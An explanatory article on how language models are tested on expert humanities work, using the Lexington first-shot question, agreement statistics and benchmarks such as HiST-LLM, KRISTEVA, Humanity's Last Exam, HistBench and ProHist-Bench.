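# Testing frontier AI systems on expert-level humanities scholarship

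## What expert work in the humanities involves and how it can be scored

Tests of AI on humanities scholarship measure how well language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, do the specialist work of historians, philosophers, literary critics and legal scholars. Many of these tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers use them to compare models, especially frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time. Forecasts of what AI will be able to do rest mostly on benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming, where a marker can usually tell a right answer from a wrong one. Historians and critics seldom produce work that can be marked this way. Klein, Martin and colleagues (2026) write in *Provocations from the Humanities for Generative AI Research* that humanities research very rarely ends in a simple conclusion,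 and that its goal is a deeper understanding of the large question behind it.

Much of the work can still be checked. A single paragraph of an article often involves both questions with one right answer and questions on which competent people still disagree, so anyone testing a model has to decide which kind to test.

### What specialists do

Historians find records, date them and decide how far to trust them. In *On the Reading of Historical Texts* (1991), the educational psychologist Samuel Wineburg described eight historians thinking aloud as they read documents about the battle of Lexington, the skirmish that opened the American Revolutionary War on 19 April 1775. One document was a letter from Joseph Warren, president of the Massachusetts Provincial Congress, to Benjamin Franklin in London. Warren called the bloodshed British vengeance on Massachusetts "for refusing with her sister colonies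 a submission to slavery". A specialist in Native American history paused at the phrase "sister colonies". He interpreted it as an appeal to the other colonies to hold together, although Warren had addressed the letter to London and mentioned no disunity. The historian reached this reading by drawing on his knowledge of colonial politics and asking what Warren wanted the letter to achieve.

*Understanding Historical Thinking at Historic Sites* (2012) lists three habits that Wineburg identified in historians' reading of documents: sourcing (looking at who produced a document before reading it), corroboration (comparing documents with one another) and contextualization (placing a document in its time and place). In a 1992 piece for the American Historical Association, Wineburg recalled a historian who paused at a document's claim that the colonists had stood in "regular order". The historian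 remembered that an earlier document had also described their formation, turned back to it, saw that it was an excerpt from a modern novel, and disregarded the detail he had remembered.

Some historical questions have answers that others can check, such as the date of a letter, the author of an unsigned pamphlet, or whether a quotation appears in the archive its footnote cites. The historian Benjamin Breen, in *AI labs need to start funding historical research* (2026), adds codebreaking and tracing texts through translations and adaptations. Other questions call for judgement, such as how much weight a witness deserves or how important an event was. Translation involves both, since a mistranslated verb is an error but choosing between two faithful renderings is a matter of judgement.

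Philosophers build and attack arguments, mostly about what Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, call conceptual questions. Nobody has realistic access to the true answers to these questions, and no method for finding them is widely accepted, but people can make progress by weighing arguments. In the paper's example, Alice proposes utilitarianism, roughly the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being. Bob may reply that our moral intuitions seem to depend on more than consequences, or that the theory struggles when the amounts of well-being are infinite. Nobody can mark Alice right or wrong, but two philosophers who disagree about utilitarianism can agree that the objection from infinity is nearly irrelevant if she has limited her claim to finite cases. Philosophy also has questions with answers that can be checked,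 such as whether a conclusion follows from its premises, whether a set of axioms for voting contradicts itself, or whether Kant wrote a sentence attributed to him.

Literary critics support their readings with details from the text. *From annotation to reasoning* (Hershcovich, Conroy and Bjerring-Hansen, 2026) gives an example from Karen Blixen's story "The Supper at Elsinore". Old Madam Bæk reaches Copenhagen after a hard winter journey, and the narrator compares her arrival to entering the "new Jerusalem". Anyone can look up the phrase's source, the Book of Revelation, but its role in the story is harder to determine. One critic may connect it with her failing health and approaching death, and another may find comedy in an old woman who inspects heaven as practically as she inspects a city street. A critic who prefers one reading can still find the other well supported. Hershcovich and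 colleagues therefore want graders to judge separately whether a response contains errors such as invented evidence, how well it ties its evidence to the reading, and how plausible the reading is. A single interpretation can also require wide knowledge. For Claude McKay's *Constab Ballads* (1912), Klein and colleagues ask for a command of McKay's version of Jamaican dialect, Caribbean history, American literature, Black studies and the physical features of the first edition.

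Legal scholars work mainly with statutes and court decisions, which often conflict. Suppose one appeal court has held that an exchange of emails can bind people to a sale of land, and another court of the same rank has held that it cannot. A scholar may look for a difference in the facts that lets both decisions stand (perhaps only the first buyer and seller typed their names at the end), or may argue that one court misread the statute and then propose a rule for the next case. A law librarian can establish whether the cases exist, whether the judges held what the scholar says they held, and whether a later court has overruled them. Other scholars will dispute whether the distinction is sound or merely convenient. Hershcovich and colleagues note that law requires reasons that readers can check against sources, doctrine and institutional procedures, so a model must give such reasons as well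 as name the winning side.

Academics already grade one another's work on qualities that require judgement. In the UK's Research Excellence Framework (REF), which informs the allocation of about £2 billion of public research money a year, expert panels assess originality, significance and rigour. The University of Aberdeen's *REF 2021 Reviewer Guidance Panel D* (2019) defines significance as the extent to which a work has influenced, or has the capacity to influence, scholarly thought, policy or practice. Under the REF's *Main Panel D supplementary criteria*, one star goes to a work of minor influence that makes an identifiable contribution without advancing existing paradigms. Experienced readers have to decide whether a work fits these descriptions, because no formula can settle it. The final criteria for the next round, which REF 2029 (2026) published on 11 November 2026, give every discipline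 the same quality definitions for the first time.

### One question, five tests

At dawn on 19 April 1775, a British column met a company of militia on Lexington Green. Someone fired, both sides began shooting, and eight Americans died. Boston 1775's *The First Shots on 19 April 1775* (2011) describes the conflicting evidence. British officers said shots came from a tavern, a meeting house or behind a hedge. The provincials all insisted that the regulars had fired first, and dozens of them signed the same two depositions saying so. A speaker in the National Constitution Center's *The Day the Revolution Began* says that no one knows who fired the first shot.

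The easiest way to ask a model this question is multiple choice, a common form of closed-answer test, in which each question has one correct answer. The options might be the regulars, the militia on the green, someone off the green, and "the surviving evidence does not settle it". A computer can score thousands of items in moments, and markers will not disagree about the result. But a model that guesses among four options will get about a quarter of the answers right, and a model that picks the last option may have weighed the depositions or may only have learned that cautious options tend to be correct. The format also fits badly with how experts think. When Wineburg asked his historians which of three pictures showed Lexington most accurately, a medievalist warned that he would choose one even though it was impossible to decide.

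Answer keys can also become outdated. According to Boston 1775, almost all American historians before the early twentieth century wrote that the British fired first, so a key from 1900 would have marked the last option wrong. Sources disagree even on the number of wounded Americans. Derek Beck gives nine in *Who Shot First?* (2014), while the National Constitution Center discussion gives ten.

A tester can instead hand the model the depositions and the officers' reports and ask for an essay. An expert prepares the marking in advance, either as a reference answer, which is a model essay for graders to compare with the response, or as a rubric, a written list of criteria, often with points. A rubric for Lexington might give one point for each of these:

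- noting that the Americans collected their depositions of 1775 to sway opinion in Britain;
- separating the officers who saw the first shots from Lieutenant Frederick Mackenzie, who was further back in the column;
- comparing Sergeant William Munroe's statement of 1775 with that of 1825, in which he recalled a man firing at the British from the tavern;
- reaching a conclusion no stronger than the evidence;
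- inventing nothing.

An essay that meets four of the five criteria scores 80 per cent. Historians' time is expensive, so testers often use an automated judge, a language model that grades other models' answers. In *Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (2026), for instance, the judge marks every criterion 0 or 1. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends checking such a judge against human graders on a representative sample. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union.

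An essay lets a grader examine the model's stated reasons. But a rubric may give no credit for ideas its author failed to foresee, so a good new argument about where the smoke rose earns nothing. An essay that mentions all five points without connecting any of them may still score very well. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also warns that automatic grading leads testers to favour abilities that a machine can score easily. Nearly three fifths of the criteria in *Can LLMs Act as Historians?* concern the organisation of facts. That may be fair, since the skill is basic to history, but it leaves less room for other skills.

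Testers can ask a model to rate objections to an argument even when historians disagree about its conclusion. Beck argues that the Americans fired first at Lexington, partly because British officers admitted that their own side fired first later that day at Concord, which suggests that they were honest about Lexington too. A tester could give the model this argument with two objections and ask it to rate the strength of each from 0 to 1. A reader of Beck's article objected that the colonists were such good marksmen that an American who fired first would have hit someone. This is weak, because Major John Pitcairn, who led the British advance party, reported that the first American shots did wound a soldier. A better objection is that Beck says both sides clear the men on the green of firing first, yet he quotes a British lieutenant, Jeremy Lister, who wrote that the company drawn up there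 gave the British "a fire" and then ran behind a wall. The tester then compares the model's ratings with those of historians. However, a model may recognise a good objection without being able to think of one.

In a blind comparison, a specialist on the Revolution and the model each write an answer, and other historians choose between the two without being told who or what wrote them. These readers can reward qualities that nobody thought to list, and the result bears directly on whether the model matches an expert. But it depends heavily on which expert wrote the human answer and how long that expert spent on it. Readers may also prefer the smoother prose, or recognize which answer the model wrote. Cooper and colleagues concealed the source of the texts they rated and still found it often obvious that a language model had written one.

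The most demanding test is a complete piece of research, in which the model has to find the evidence and sustain an original argument. Harold Murdock, a bank vice-president with a private collection of manuscripts, did this kind of work on the battle of Lexington. In 1916 he read a paper called "Historic Doubts on Lexington" to the Massachusetts Historical Society. American Heritage's *Harold Murdock's "The Nineteenth of April 1775"* credits him as the first to explore the traditional account of the battle fully and discredit it. Such a test measures what people want to know, but it takes days of specialist reading to produce one data point, and the verdict can change as new documents turn up. If a person chose the topic or steered the drafts, graders will also struggle to tell how much of the result is the model's work.

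### The statistics of agreement

All these designs except multiple choice rely on people's judgements, so researchers need to know how closely a model's scores match the experts' and how closely independent experts match one another, which is called inter-rater agreement. When experts disagree, even flawless answers cannot be expected to earn full marks.

The Pearson correlation, written r, measures how far two sets of scores rise and fall together along a straight line. It runs from −1 (exactly opposite) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1:

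r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Here x and y are the two graders' scores for the same essay, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages. If one grader gives four essays 2, 4, 6 and 8, and a colleague gives them 4, 2, 8 and 6, both average 5. The first grader's distances from the average are −3, −1, 1 and 3, and the second's are −1, −3, 3 and 1. The products of these distances add up to 12, and each grader's squared distances add up to 20, so r is 12/20, or 0.6. A consistent difference in harshness doesn't affect r, so a grader who gives every essay two points less than a colleague has a correlation of 1 with that colleague.

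Rank correlation uses only the order of the scores, so it suits data like Wineburg's, in which historians ranked the Lexington documents by trustworthiness. The common version, Spearman's, is 1 − 6Σd²/[n(n² − 1)], where n is the number of items and d is the difference between an item's two ranks. If two historians rank four documents and differ only in the order of the top two, the squared differences add up to 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8. Rank correlation and Pearson correlation can differ when one score is extreme. If one grader gives scores of 1, 2, 3 and 10 and another gives the same items 1, 2, 3 and 4, the rank correlation is 1 and the Pearson correlation is about 0.89.

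Kappa is for categories, such as "meets the criterion" and "does not". It corrects for the agreement that two graders would reach by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Reporting only the percentage of answers on which two graders agree can hide how much agreement would be expected by chance. Kappa corrects for this. If two graders each pass five of ten answers and agree on eight, expected chance agreement is 50 per cent, and kappa is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.6. If each instead passes nine and they still agree on eight, expected chance agreement is 82 per cent (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), and kappa falls to about −0.11.

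### Why mathematics and coding are easier to score

A programmer can run a program against a set of tests, and a mathematician can write a proof in a formal language and have a computer check every step. Both are verifiable tasks, meaning that people can check the results easily and decisively, without relying on anyone's opinion of how persuasive the work is. Such checks also help in training, because developers can let a model attempt a problem many times and reward the attempts that pass. Cooper and colleagues observe that the rapid progress of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, has come on tasks with this kind of feedback. Breen thinks that being able to clearly prove or disprove a claim is a key part of why these models have succeeded so widely in mathematics but not in the humanities, which affects how far forecasts for one field apply to the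 other.

Mathematics and the humanities each include both questions with checkable answers and questions of judgment. Mathematicians argue about which theorems matter, and they can't settle that with a proof checker. A historian who breaks a cipher has a result nearly as decisive as a proof, since a wrong key normally produces gibberish. One of Breen's conditions for a problem that AI can tackle is that the necessary records exist in digital form.

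## Tests with one correct answer

Researchers have built closed-answer tests for the parts of the humanities that have checkable answers. HiST-LLM takes its questions from an existing historical databank, and KRISTEVA takes its questions from existing student essays. For HistBench and Humanity's Last Exam, specialists wrote new questions and the organisers removed those that models could already answer. This filtering makes a low score harder to interpret.

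### Questions from a databank and a classroom

The Seshat Global History Databank records facts about past societies in a standard form, such as whether a kingdom had full-time soldiers or a written legal code. Hauser, Kondor and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models' Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)*, turned part of it into a test. The subset contains about 36,000 data points on 600 societies from the Neolithic to the Industrial Revolution. Historians and graduate research assistants assembled and reviewed the information, drawing on more than 2,700 scholarly references. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HiST-LLM*, a page with the models' answers to every item, each of the 36,577 questions names a society, a period and a characteristic. The model must choose among "present", "inferred present", "inferred absent" and "absent".

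The two "inferred" options require judging the evidence. Suppose archaeologists have found iron tools from the centuries before and after a kingdom, but none from the kingdom itself. Its people almost certainly had iron, so a careful researcher would enter "inferred present". Likewise, if a state left thousands of tax records and none of them mentions coins, "inferred absent" is reasonable even without direct evidence that coins were unknown. The correct answer therefore depends on both what historians believe about a society and how directly the evidence supports that belief. A model that answers "present" in the iron case gets no mark, even though it is right about the history.

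Hauser and colleagues tested seven models from the OpenAI, Gemini and Llama families. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of a model's success rates on the four possible answers. If "present" were the correct answer to 70 of 100 questions and each of the other answers were correct for ten, a model that always chose "present" would have a plain accuracy of 70 per cent but a balanced accuracy of 25 per cent, the same as guessing. The seven models' balanced accuracy ranged from 33.6 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B to 46 per cent for GPT-4-Turbo. Their plain accuracy was higher, at 53.0 per cent for GPT-4-Turbo and 53.2 per cent for Llama-3.1-70B in Stanford AIMS Lab's figures, so the models must have done better on the more common answers.

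Hauser and colleagues conclude that the models fall short of expert comprehension. But they measure the models against the combined knowledge of everyone who filled in the databank, and a specialist on Han China would presumably lose plenty of marks on Polynesia. The databank also has limits. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) point out in *On Path to Multimodal Historical Reasoning* that HiST-LLM's creators acknowledge that they drew mostly on sources in English and that the assistants' backgrounds may have influenced how they defined the variables.

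The models' performance varied more by period than by region. The more advanced models did best on the Americas and worst on Oceania and sub-Saharan Africa. The models did better on earlier periods, even though historians have written far more about recent centuries. One possible reason is that early societies lacked many of the institutions in the databank, which would make "absent" a fairly safe guess. That can't explain a similar pattern in *Lost in Historical Time* (2026), a test built on Poland's school-leaving history exams of 2023 to 2025. On its short-answer questions, models were nearly perfect on antiquity, but their scores varied widely on twentieth-century Poland, including the communist period. Many countries teach ancient history in school, whereas the details of Polish politics under communism mostly interest Poles, so how often the same facts recur may matter more than how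 much has been written about a period.

HiST-LLM appears to have no published scores for models released in 2026. Stanford AIMS Lab lists only the original seven models, and *Reasoning4Sciences*, a survey from June 2026, reports that nobody had systematically compared reasoning models with other models on historical tasks. The 46 per cent figure is for a model from early 2024.

*KRISTEVA* (Sui, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) is a similar test for literary criticism. It draws on 49 exam essays from an introductory university course taken mostly by first-year students. Each essay is a close reading, an interpretation of a short passage based on details of its language. Sui and colleagues left out essays with grades below 80 per cent, used GPT-4o to extract the students' points, and turned these into 1,331 multiple-choice questions. The questions cover eleven tasks, which follow steps that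 students learn in the course. A model has to name a stylistic feature such as a metaphor, find it in the passage and say what it achieves, then choose a relevant piece of historical or literary context and connect the two.

Nineteen models scored between 49.7 and 69.7 per cent on a test where guessing would earn about 25 per cent. Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, came first, ahead of GPT-4o (67.5 per cent) and the reasoning model o1-preview (66.8 per cent). Three doctoral students in the humanities answered samples of the questions, and Sui and colleagues report that the models trailed experienced readers on 10 of the 11 tasks. But that result compares the best model on each task with the best of the three readers on that task. The readers' average over the whole test was 65.6 per cent, lower than Phi-4's score, and their average beat Phi-4 on only four of the 11 tasks. The samples were also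 very small. On the task of ranking features by significance, one reader scored 75 per cent and the other two scored zero.

A doctoral student who misses a question may disagree with the first-year student whose essay supplied the answer. The readers also did not agree especially well with one another. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, ranged from 0.52 to 0.64. Sui and colleagues accept that a passage can have several good readings. They asked the instructor to check that each correct answer allowed three less reasonable alternatives, so "correct" in KRISTEVA means the most reasonable of four options. This is a sensible way to mark criticism by machine, but it makes the wrong options as important as the right one.

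o1-preview wrote the wrong options for seven of the tasks. On each of these seven, the best model scored more than 67 per cent, while no model scored above 63 per cent on any of the other four. Perhaps models can easily reject wrong options written by another model, and Sui and colleagues warn that the machine-written options may favour models. But the human readers also did worse on the same four tasks, so those tasks may just be harder. All nineteen models date from 2024 or earlier.

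### Questions that models had failed

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions on more than a hundred subjects. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, and the data company Scale AI released it in early 2025. Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics and people with graduate degrees, wrote the questions for a share of $500,000 in prizes and co-authorship of the paper on the exam, which the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) published as *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Mathematics makes up 41 per cent of the exam. The humanities and social sciences together make up 9 per cent, or about 225 questions, so individual disciplines have very few. Sui and colleagues counted eight questions on English literature and 15 on poetry, and Qiu and colleagues found 56 on history.

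The organisers banned open-ended questions and subjective interpretations. About a quarter of the questions are multiple choice, with at least five options, and the rest require a short exact answer. In one, the model has to translate a line of Palmyrene, the Aramaic dialect of Palmyra, Syria, from a Roman tombstone. The contributor gives the line in Latin letters, without vowels: RGYNʾ BT ḤRY BR ʿTʾ ḤBL. RGYNʾ is the name Regina, BT ḤRY means a freed slave woman, BR ʿTʾ is the name Barates, and ḤBL is an expression of grief. The translation is "Regina, freedwoman of Barates, alas."

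A model that gets this right has shown some command of a rare language, unless it has memorised a published translation. The stone, which stood at South Shields in northern England, also has a longer Latin text adding that Regina was Barates's wife, died at thirty and belonged to the Catuvellauni, a British people. A historian would want to know why Barates left the marriage out of the version in his own language. That question has no agreed answer, so it could not appear in the exam.

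Contributors can sometimes avoid such disagreement by naming the scholars to follow. In another question, the model has to list the closed syllables (those that end in a consonant) in a verse of the Hebrew Psalms. The answer depends on how one reconstructs medieval pronunciation, so the contributor names Geoffrey Khan and three other scholars whose research the model should use. The model still has to recall their work and apply it correctly, but it doesn't have to assess whether it is right.

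Before any person reviewed a question, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 tried to answer it. Two other OpenAI models also attempted the questions without images. An exact-answer question went forward only if every model failed, but a multiple-choice question could go forward if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed this filter. Reviewers then cut these to the 2,500 in the public exam.

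When the same models sat the finished exam, GPT-4o scored 2.7 per cent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6 and o1 8.0. The organisers call these low scores "partially by design". The models scored above zero largely because their answers vary from one attempt to the next. Suppose one model can answer 900 of 1,000 hard specialist questions and a much weaker one can answer only 100. If the organisers test each model only on the questions it couldn't answer, both will score about zero. The launch scores therefore show that experts could find questions the models couldn't answer, but not how hard the experts had to look. They also don't show whether the models were worse at classics than at chemistry, because the organisers filtered both subjects in the same way.

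The filter does not fully explain the low scores. DeepSeek-R1, which the organisers had not used to filter questions, scored only 8.5 per cent on those without images, so questions that the filtering models got wrong were evidently hard for a different model too.

Keeping only questions that models fail also increases the proportion whose official answers are wrong. When a contributor's answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly counts as failing, and the question passes the filter. Suppose 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have wrong answers and models solve 80 per cent of the other 950. All 50 faulty questions pass along with 190 sound ones, so the share of faulty questions rises from 5 per cent to about 21 per cent. Reviewers can catch some of them later. After two audits of 200 questions each, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI put the rate of expert disagreement in the public exam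 at 15.4 per cent, so even a model that answered every question correctly might score well below 100.

Newer models, which had not been used in the filter, soon did much better. GPT-5 scored 25.3 per cent, and by January 2026 Gemini 3 Pro Preview led with 38.3 per cent, according to the University of Sydney's *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (2026). Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models, now lists the original exam among its "legacy evaluations" in *Intelligence Benchmarking*. In October, it replaced the exam with HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Claude Opus 5.5 leads on this version with 68 per cent, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 64 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 60.

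The scores of 38 and 68 per cent come from different sets of questions, so the change between them doesn't measure progress on one test. Removing faulty questions raises scores even if the models haven't improved. But if all the disputed 15.4 per cent of questions were faulty and Gemini 3 Pro Preview had missed every one, dropping them would have raised its score only to about 45 per cent. Most of the increase probably comes from better models, unless the refined version is also easier in other ways.

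Artificial Analysis gives no separate score for the humanities, but it divides HLE-Diamond equally between reasoning and knowledge questions. The two leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, both score 78 per cent on reasoning, but only 58 and 50 per cent respectively on knowledge. The organisers of the original exam gave "precise historical details, trivia and local customs" as examples of the specific knowledge they wanted. If the humanities questions tend to test this kind of knowledge, the overall scores may overstate how well the models do on them.

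Qiu and colleagues built HistBench to test history. More than 40 contributors, from research assistants to professors, wrote its 414 questions. Of these, 306 require an exact answer and 108 are multiple choice. The sources are in 29 languages, and many are manuscripts, photographs, inscriptions or recordings. Qiu and colleagues used a milder filter, dropping any question that more than two models solved without the supporting material.

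They sorted the remaining questions into three levels of difficulty. Research assistants wrote most of the 166 questions at Level 1, graduate students and early-career researchers most of the 172 at Level 2, and senior scholars most of the 76 at Level 3. A question ranks higher if its source is rare, hard to read, in a difficult language or in several formats, or if answering it takes more disciplines or more steps of reasoning. At Level 1, a model may have to identify the papyrus that contains three given lines of Greek verse. One Level 3 question gives a damaged passage in Old Uighur, a medieval Turkic language, and the model has to identify the man called "samtso ačari". The options include Xuanzang, a Chinese monk who travelled to India in the seventh century, and Śīlabhadra, his teacher there. A specialist can work out that the man is Xuanzang, because *samtso* renders a Chinese title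 he held, for a master of the Buddhist scriptures, and because Śīlabhadra appears in the passage under his own name.

Qiu and colleagues also built HistAgent, a system that gives GPT-4o tools for reading handwriting, translating, tracing images and searching scholarly literature. They compared it with an open-source research agent, also running on GPT-4o, and with five models that could search the web. These are the percentages of questions that each system answered correctly at the first attempt:

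| System | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 18.1 | 41.3 | 43.4 | 32.4 |
| o4-mini-high | 28.9 | 32.0 | 31.6 | 30.7 |
| HistAgent | 28.9 | 23.8 | 32.9 | 27.5 |
| Open-source research agent | 16.3 | 23.3 | 22.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-4o | 13.9 | 21.5 | 22.4 | 18.6 |
| Grok 3 | 13.3 | 19.8 | 22.4 | 17.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.5 | 18.6 | 11.8 | 14.5 |

The specialised tools clearly helped GPT-4o. With two attempts at each question, HistAgent got 36.5 per cent right, and Qiu and colleagues base their claim that it matches or outperforms stronger models such as o3 on that score. On a single attempt, o3 and o4-mini-high both scored higher than HistAgent, but the abstract omits this comparison. Qiu and colleagues report no scores for human historians.

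Every system scored higher at Level 3 than at Level 1, and o3's score more than doubled. Dead languages and rare scripts are hard for most people but may be less of an obstacle to a model trained on many texts in them. The filter could also have produced this pattern. If it removed most of the easy Level 1 questions because models could answer them, the ones left would be the awkward ones, perhaps because the answer appears only in a single obscure catalogue. Separating these explanations would require knowing how many questions the filter removed at each level.

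Qiu and colleagues also used the 56 history questions from Humanity's Last Exam. HistAgent answered 16 correctly at the first attempt, the open-source agent ten, and GPT-4o with web search five. GPT-4o was one of the models used to filter out easier questions from that exam, so it had already failed nearly all of these without tools. HistAgent's 16 correct answers suggest that some of GPT-4o's failures came from a lack of access to sources. With so few questions, though, HistAgent's score of 29 per cent has a margin of error of about 12 points either way. HistBench, like HiST-LLM, appears to have no published scores for 2026 models. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam have risen rapidly, which suggests that HistBench's 2025 scores are now well out of date.

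### Recognising an answer and doing the work

Closed questions measure recall well, but scores depend heavily on their format. *EduArt* (Spinaci, Klic and Colavizza, 2026) tests twelve models on 871 art history questions from Italian textbook exercises and the American Advanced Placement exam. The questions are school-level because experts often dispute the answers to harder ones, such as who painted a particular picture. They all have agreed answers and come in seven formats. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 94.6 per cent of the ordinary multiple-choice questions correctly, but filled in only 23.9 per cent of blanks correctly without a list of words to choose from. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 94.3 per cent on multiple choice and 6.2 per cent when it had to find the wrong words in a text.

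Some of this gap may be due to language, since all the questions outside multiple choice were in Italian. Spinaci and colleagues still found large differences between formats after allowing for this. Other models also did much better, with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scoring 78.8 per cent on finding errors. But a historian who wants a model to check a catalogue entry for mistakes would learn little from the model's multiple-choice score.

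Inference is harder to measure with closed questions, since a model could identify Xuanzang from the Chinese title, from memory of a translation, or by picking one of five names at random. Qiu and colleagues therefore had the question writers examine 100 responses. The writers checked the cited sources, considered whether the model could have reached the answer by coincidence, and accepted a response only if its reasoning supported the conclusion. This tests historical reasoning much better than checking the final answer alone, but it requires the expert labour that closed questions are supposed to save.

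HistBench also comes closest to testing how models handle sources, since many of its questions require them to read a manuscript or trace a quotation. But the person who wrote the question has already done part of the historian's job. When a question supplies a deed from colonial New England and five possible relationships between two of the people involved, the deed is relevant and one of the five is right. Historians in an archive have to decide which of several hundred deeds to read, and they may find that none of them answers the question.

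They also have to say when the evidence runs out. HiST-LLM's "inferred" options give some credit for this, but most closed tests give none. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* notes that the main score on Humanity's Last Exam gives no credit for "I don't know", so guessing never lowers a model's score. The exam also measures calibration error, the gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. Answers given with 90 per cent confidence should be right nine times out of ten. GPT-4o's calibration error was 89 per cent and GPT-5's was 50 per cent, so both were often confident and wrong. Calibration may matter more than accuracy to a scholar who plans to rely on a model's reading of an inscription.

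The University of Sydney article argues that a test score is informative about a human candidate but, for a model, measures only performance on the test. That claim is too strong, because a model that can translate an unfamiliar line of Palmyrene has a skill that historians can use. But a high score is much weaker evidence that a model could choose a worthwhile question, weigh conflicting witnesses or defend an interpretation against a rival. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI similarly say that high accuracy on the exam would show expert-level performance on closed questions but would not, on its own, suggest that a model could do research independently.

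## Open questions graded against experts' answers

People who do well on multiple-choice questions don't always write good arguments. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026) reviews methods for grading legal answers and cites an experiment in which law students had help from GPT-4. Their results rose by 29 percentile points on multiple-choice questions but didn't improve on essays.

Three recent benchmarks require written answers from models. ProHist-Bench covers history, LALA covers literature and language, and LEXam covers law. All three use reference answers or rubrics written by experts, so a model may lose marks because the expert favoured a different reading.

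### A history test with 10,891 criteria

*Can LLMs Act as Historians?* introduced ProHist-Bench in April 2026. All 400 questions concern the examinations through which Chinese dynasties chose officials for about 1,300 years. Historians tend to know one field deeply, so the benchmark's creators picked a single field, arguing that research methods are often similar from one to the next. Six historians wrote the questions and drew the answers from 125 works, including examination archives and recent journal articles. There are four kinds of task:

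- explaining a term (90 questions);
- setting out facts, such as how Qing officials searched candidates to prevent cheating (150);
- historical reasoning, such as describing what scholars have argued about the examinations and social change (120);
- writing an examination essay in the role of a candidate from a particular dynasty (40).

Each question has its own rubric, with 27 criteria on average. One question is to define *zhujuan*, the "vermilion script". According to the reference answer, officials under Emperor Zhenzong of the Song dynasty began to seal each exam paper to hide the candidate's identity, and scribes then copied it in red ink. A response earns three points for explaining that the scribes copied the candidate's own ink script in red, and three more for saying this was meant to stop examiners from showing favouritism. It loses three points for forcing in social-science theory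 and five for inventing a source.

An automated judge decides which criteria a response meets, and a formula turns the points into a Rubric Score:

RS = max[0, (ΣI_b·w_b + ΣI_p·w_p) / Σw_b]

Here w_b is the number of points for a criterion, and w_p is the number of points for a penalty, which is negative. I_b and I_p are 1 if the judge finds that the criterion or penalty applies and 0 if not. If a definition has 18 criteria worth three points each, the total is 54. A response that meets six of them and loses five points for inventing a source scores (18 − 5)/54, or 24 per cent.

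Actual scores on the first three tasks were about that low. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B scored 28.1 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 26.9. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 26.7 in the paper's main table but 29.3 in a more detailed one, which would put it first. GPT-5.2 scored 14.1 with extended reasoning, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 13.0. All 18 models date from 2025, so the results don't show what current frontier models can do.

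The human baseline makes these scores look less bad. It comes from about 20 history professors and doctoral students, working either from memory or with reference works:

| Task | Historians, from memory | Historians, with references | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining terms | 35.0 | 74.0 | 35.6 | 31.2 |
| Setting out facts | 22.0 | 52.0 | 39.6 | 36.9 |
| Historical reasoning | 31.0 | 56.0 | 27.3 | 33.8 |
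| Average | 29.3 | 60.7 | 34.2 | 34.0 |

The models' scores here differ from those above, presumably because the historians answered only some of the questions. The two best models did slightly better than the historians did from memory. The historians were ahead overall only when they could look things up, though the paper concludes that a "significant proficiency gap" separates models from professionals. The models never had the same books. In a separate experiment they received passages from Chinese Wikipedia, which on average helped less than a more detailed prompt did. Even with references, the historians missed about 40 per cent of the marks, so a perfect score is not a realistic standard.

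The rubrics explain much of this. Of all 10,891 criteria, 59 per cent are about organising facts, and the share rises to 65 per cent without the essay task. The historians tried to correct for this by giving harder skills more points. A criterion for organising facts is worth three points, one for reasoning from evidence four, and one for bringing together scholars' views five. But only 97 criteria concern scholars' views. If every criterion carries the standard points for its category, organising facts still accounts for about 62 per cent of the marks on the first three tasks, while comparison, reasoning from evidence, overall evaluation and scholars' views together account for less than 14 per cent.

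The score mostly measures how many of the expert's facts appear in the response, which depends partly on how much the model writes. Most people asked to define a term would not volunteer 18 facts about it. When a prompt told the models to consider what happened, why, when, where, how and who was involved, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score doubled to 26.0 and Kimi K2's rose from 22.8 to 36.1, though DeepSeek-R1's hardly changed. The prompt contained no historical information, so Claude and Kimi must already have been able to supply more of the facts than their first answers included.

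A low total also doesn't mean that a model reasons worse than it remembers. Qwen3-235B met 38 per cent of the criteria for reasoning from evidence but only 25 per cent of those for organising facts. The models were weakest on scholars' views, where the best met 23 per cent of the criteria and most met 12 per cent or fewer. The paper interprets this as an inability to resolve conflicting historical records, which goes too far, at least for the sample question on the Tang and Song dynasties. One of that question's criteria gives five points for mentioning the early twentieth-century Japanese historian Naitō Konan's theory that the examinations changed fundamentally between the two periods. A model can earn those points without deciding whether Naitō was right.

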